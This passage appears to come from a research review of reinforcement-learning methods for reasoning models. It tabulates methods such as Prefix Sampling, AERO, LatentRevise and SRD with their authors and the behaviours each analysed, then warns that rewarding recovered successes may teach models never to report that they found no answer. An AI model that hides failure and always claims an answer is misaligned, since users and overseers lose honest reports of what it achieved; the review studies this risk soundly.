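| Prefix Sampling | Zhu and colleagues | None beyond individual examples |
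| AERO | Zhang and colleagues | None |
| Entropy-guided shaping, separate test | *Zone of Proximal Policy Optimization* | None |
| LatentRevise | Guo and colleagues | Length and self-correction in recovered attempts, not in the trained model |
| Sub-questions | Liu and colleagues | Answer length, useful steps and position of the first error |
| SRD | Zhang and colleagues | Word choice and response length |

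None of these experiments tested whether a model learned when to stop working on a problem. A method that turns failures into successes could make this harder to learn, because it rewards the model for finding an answer but never for reporting that it found none.
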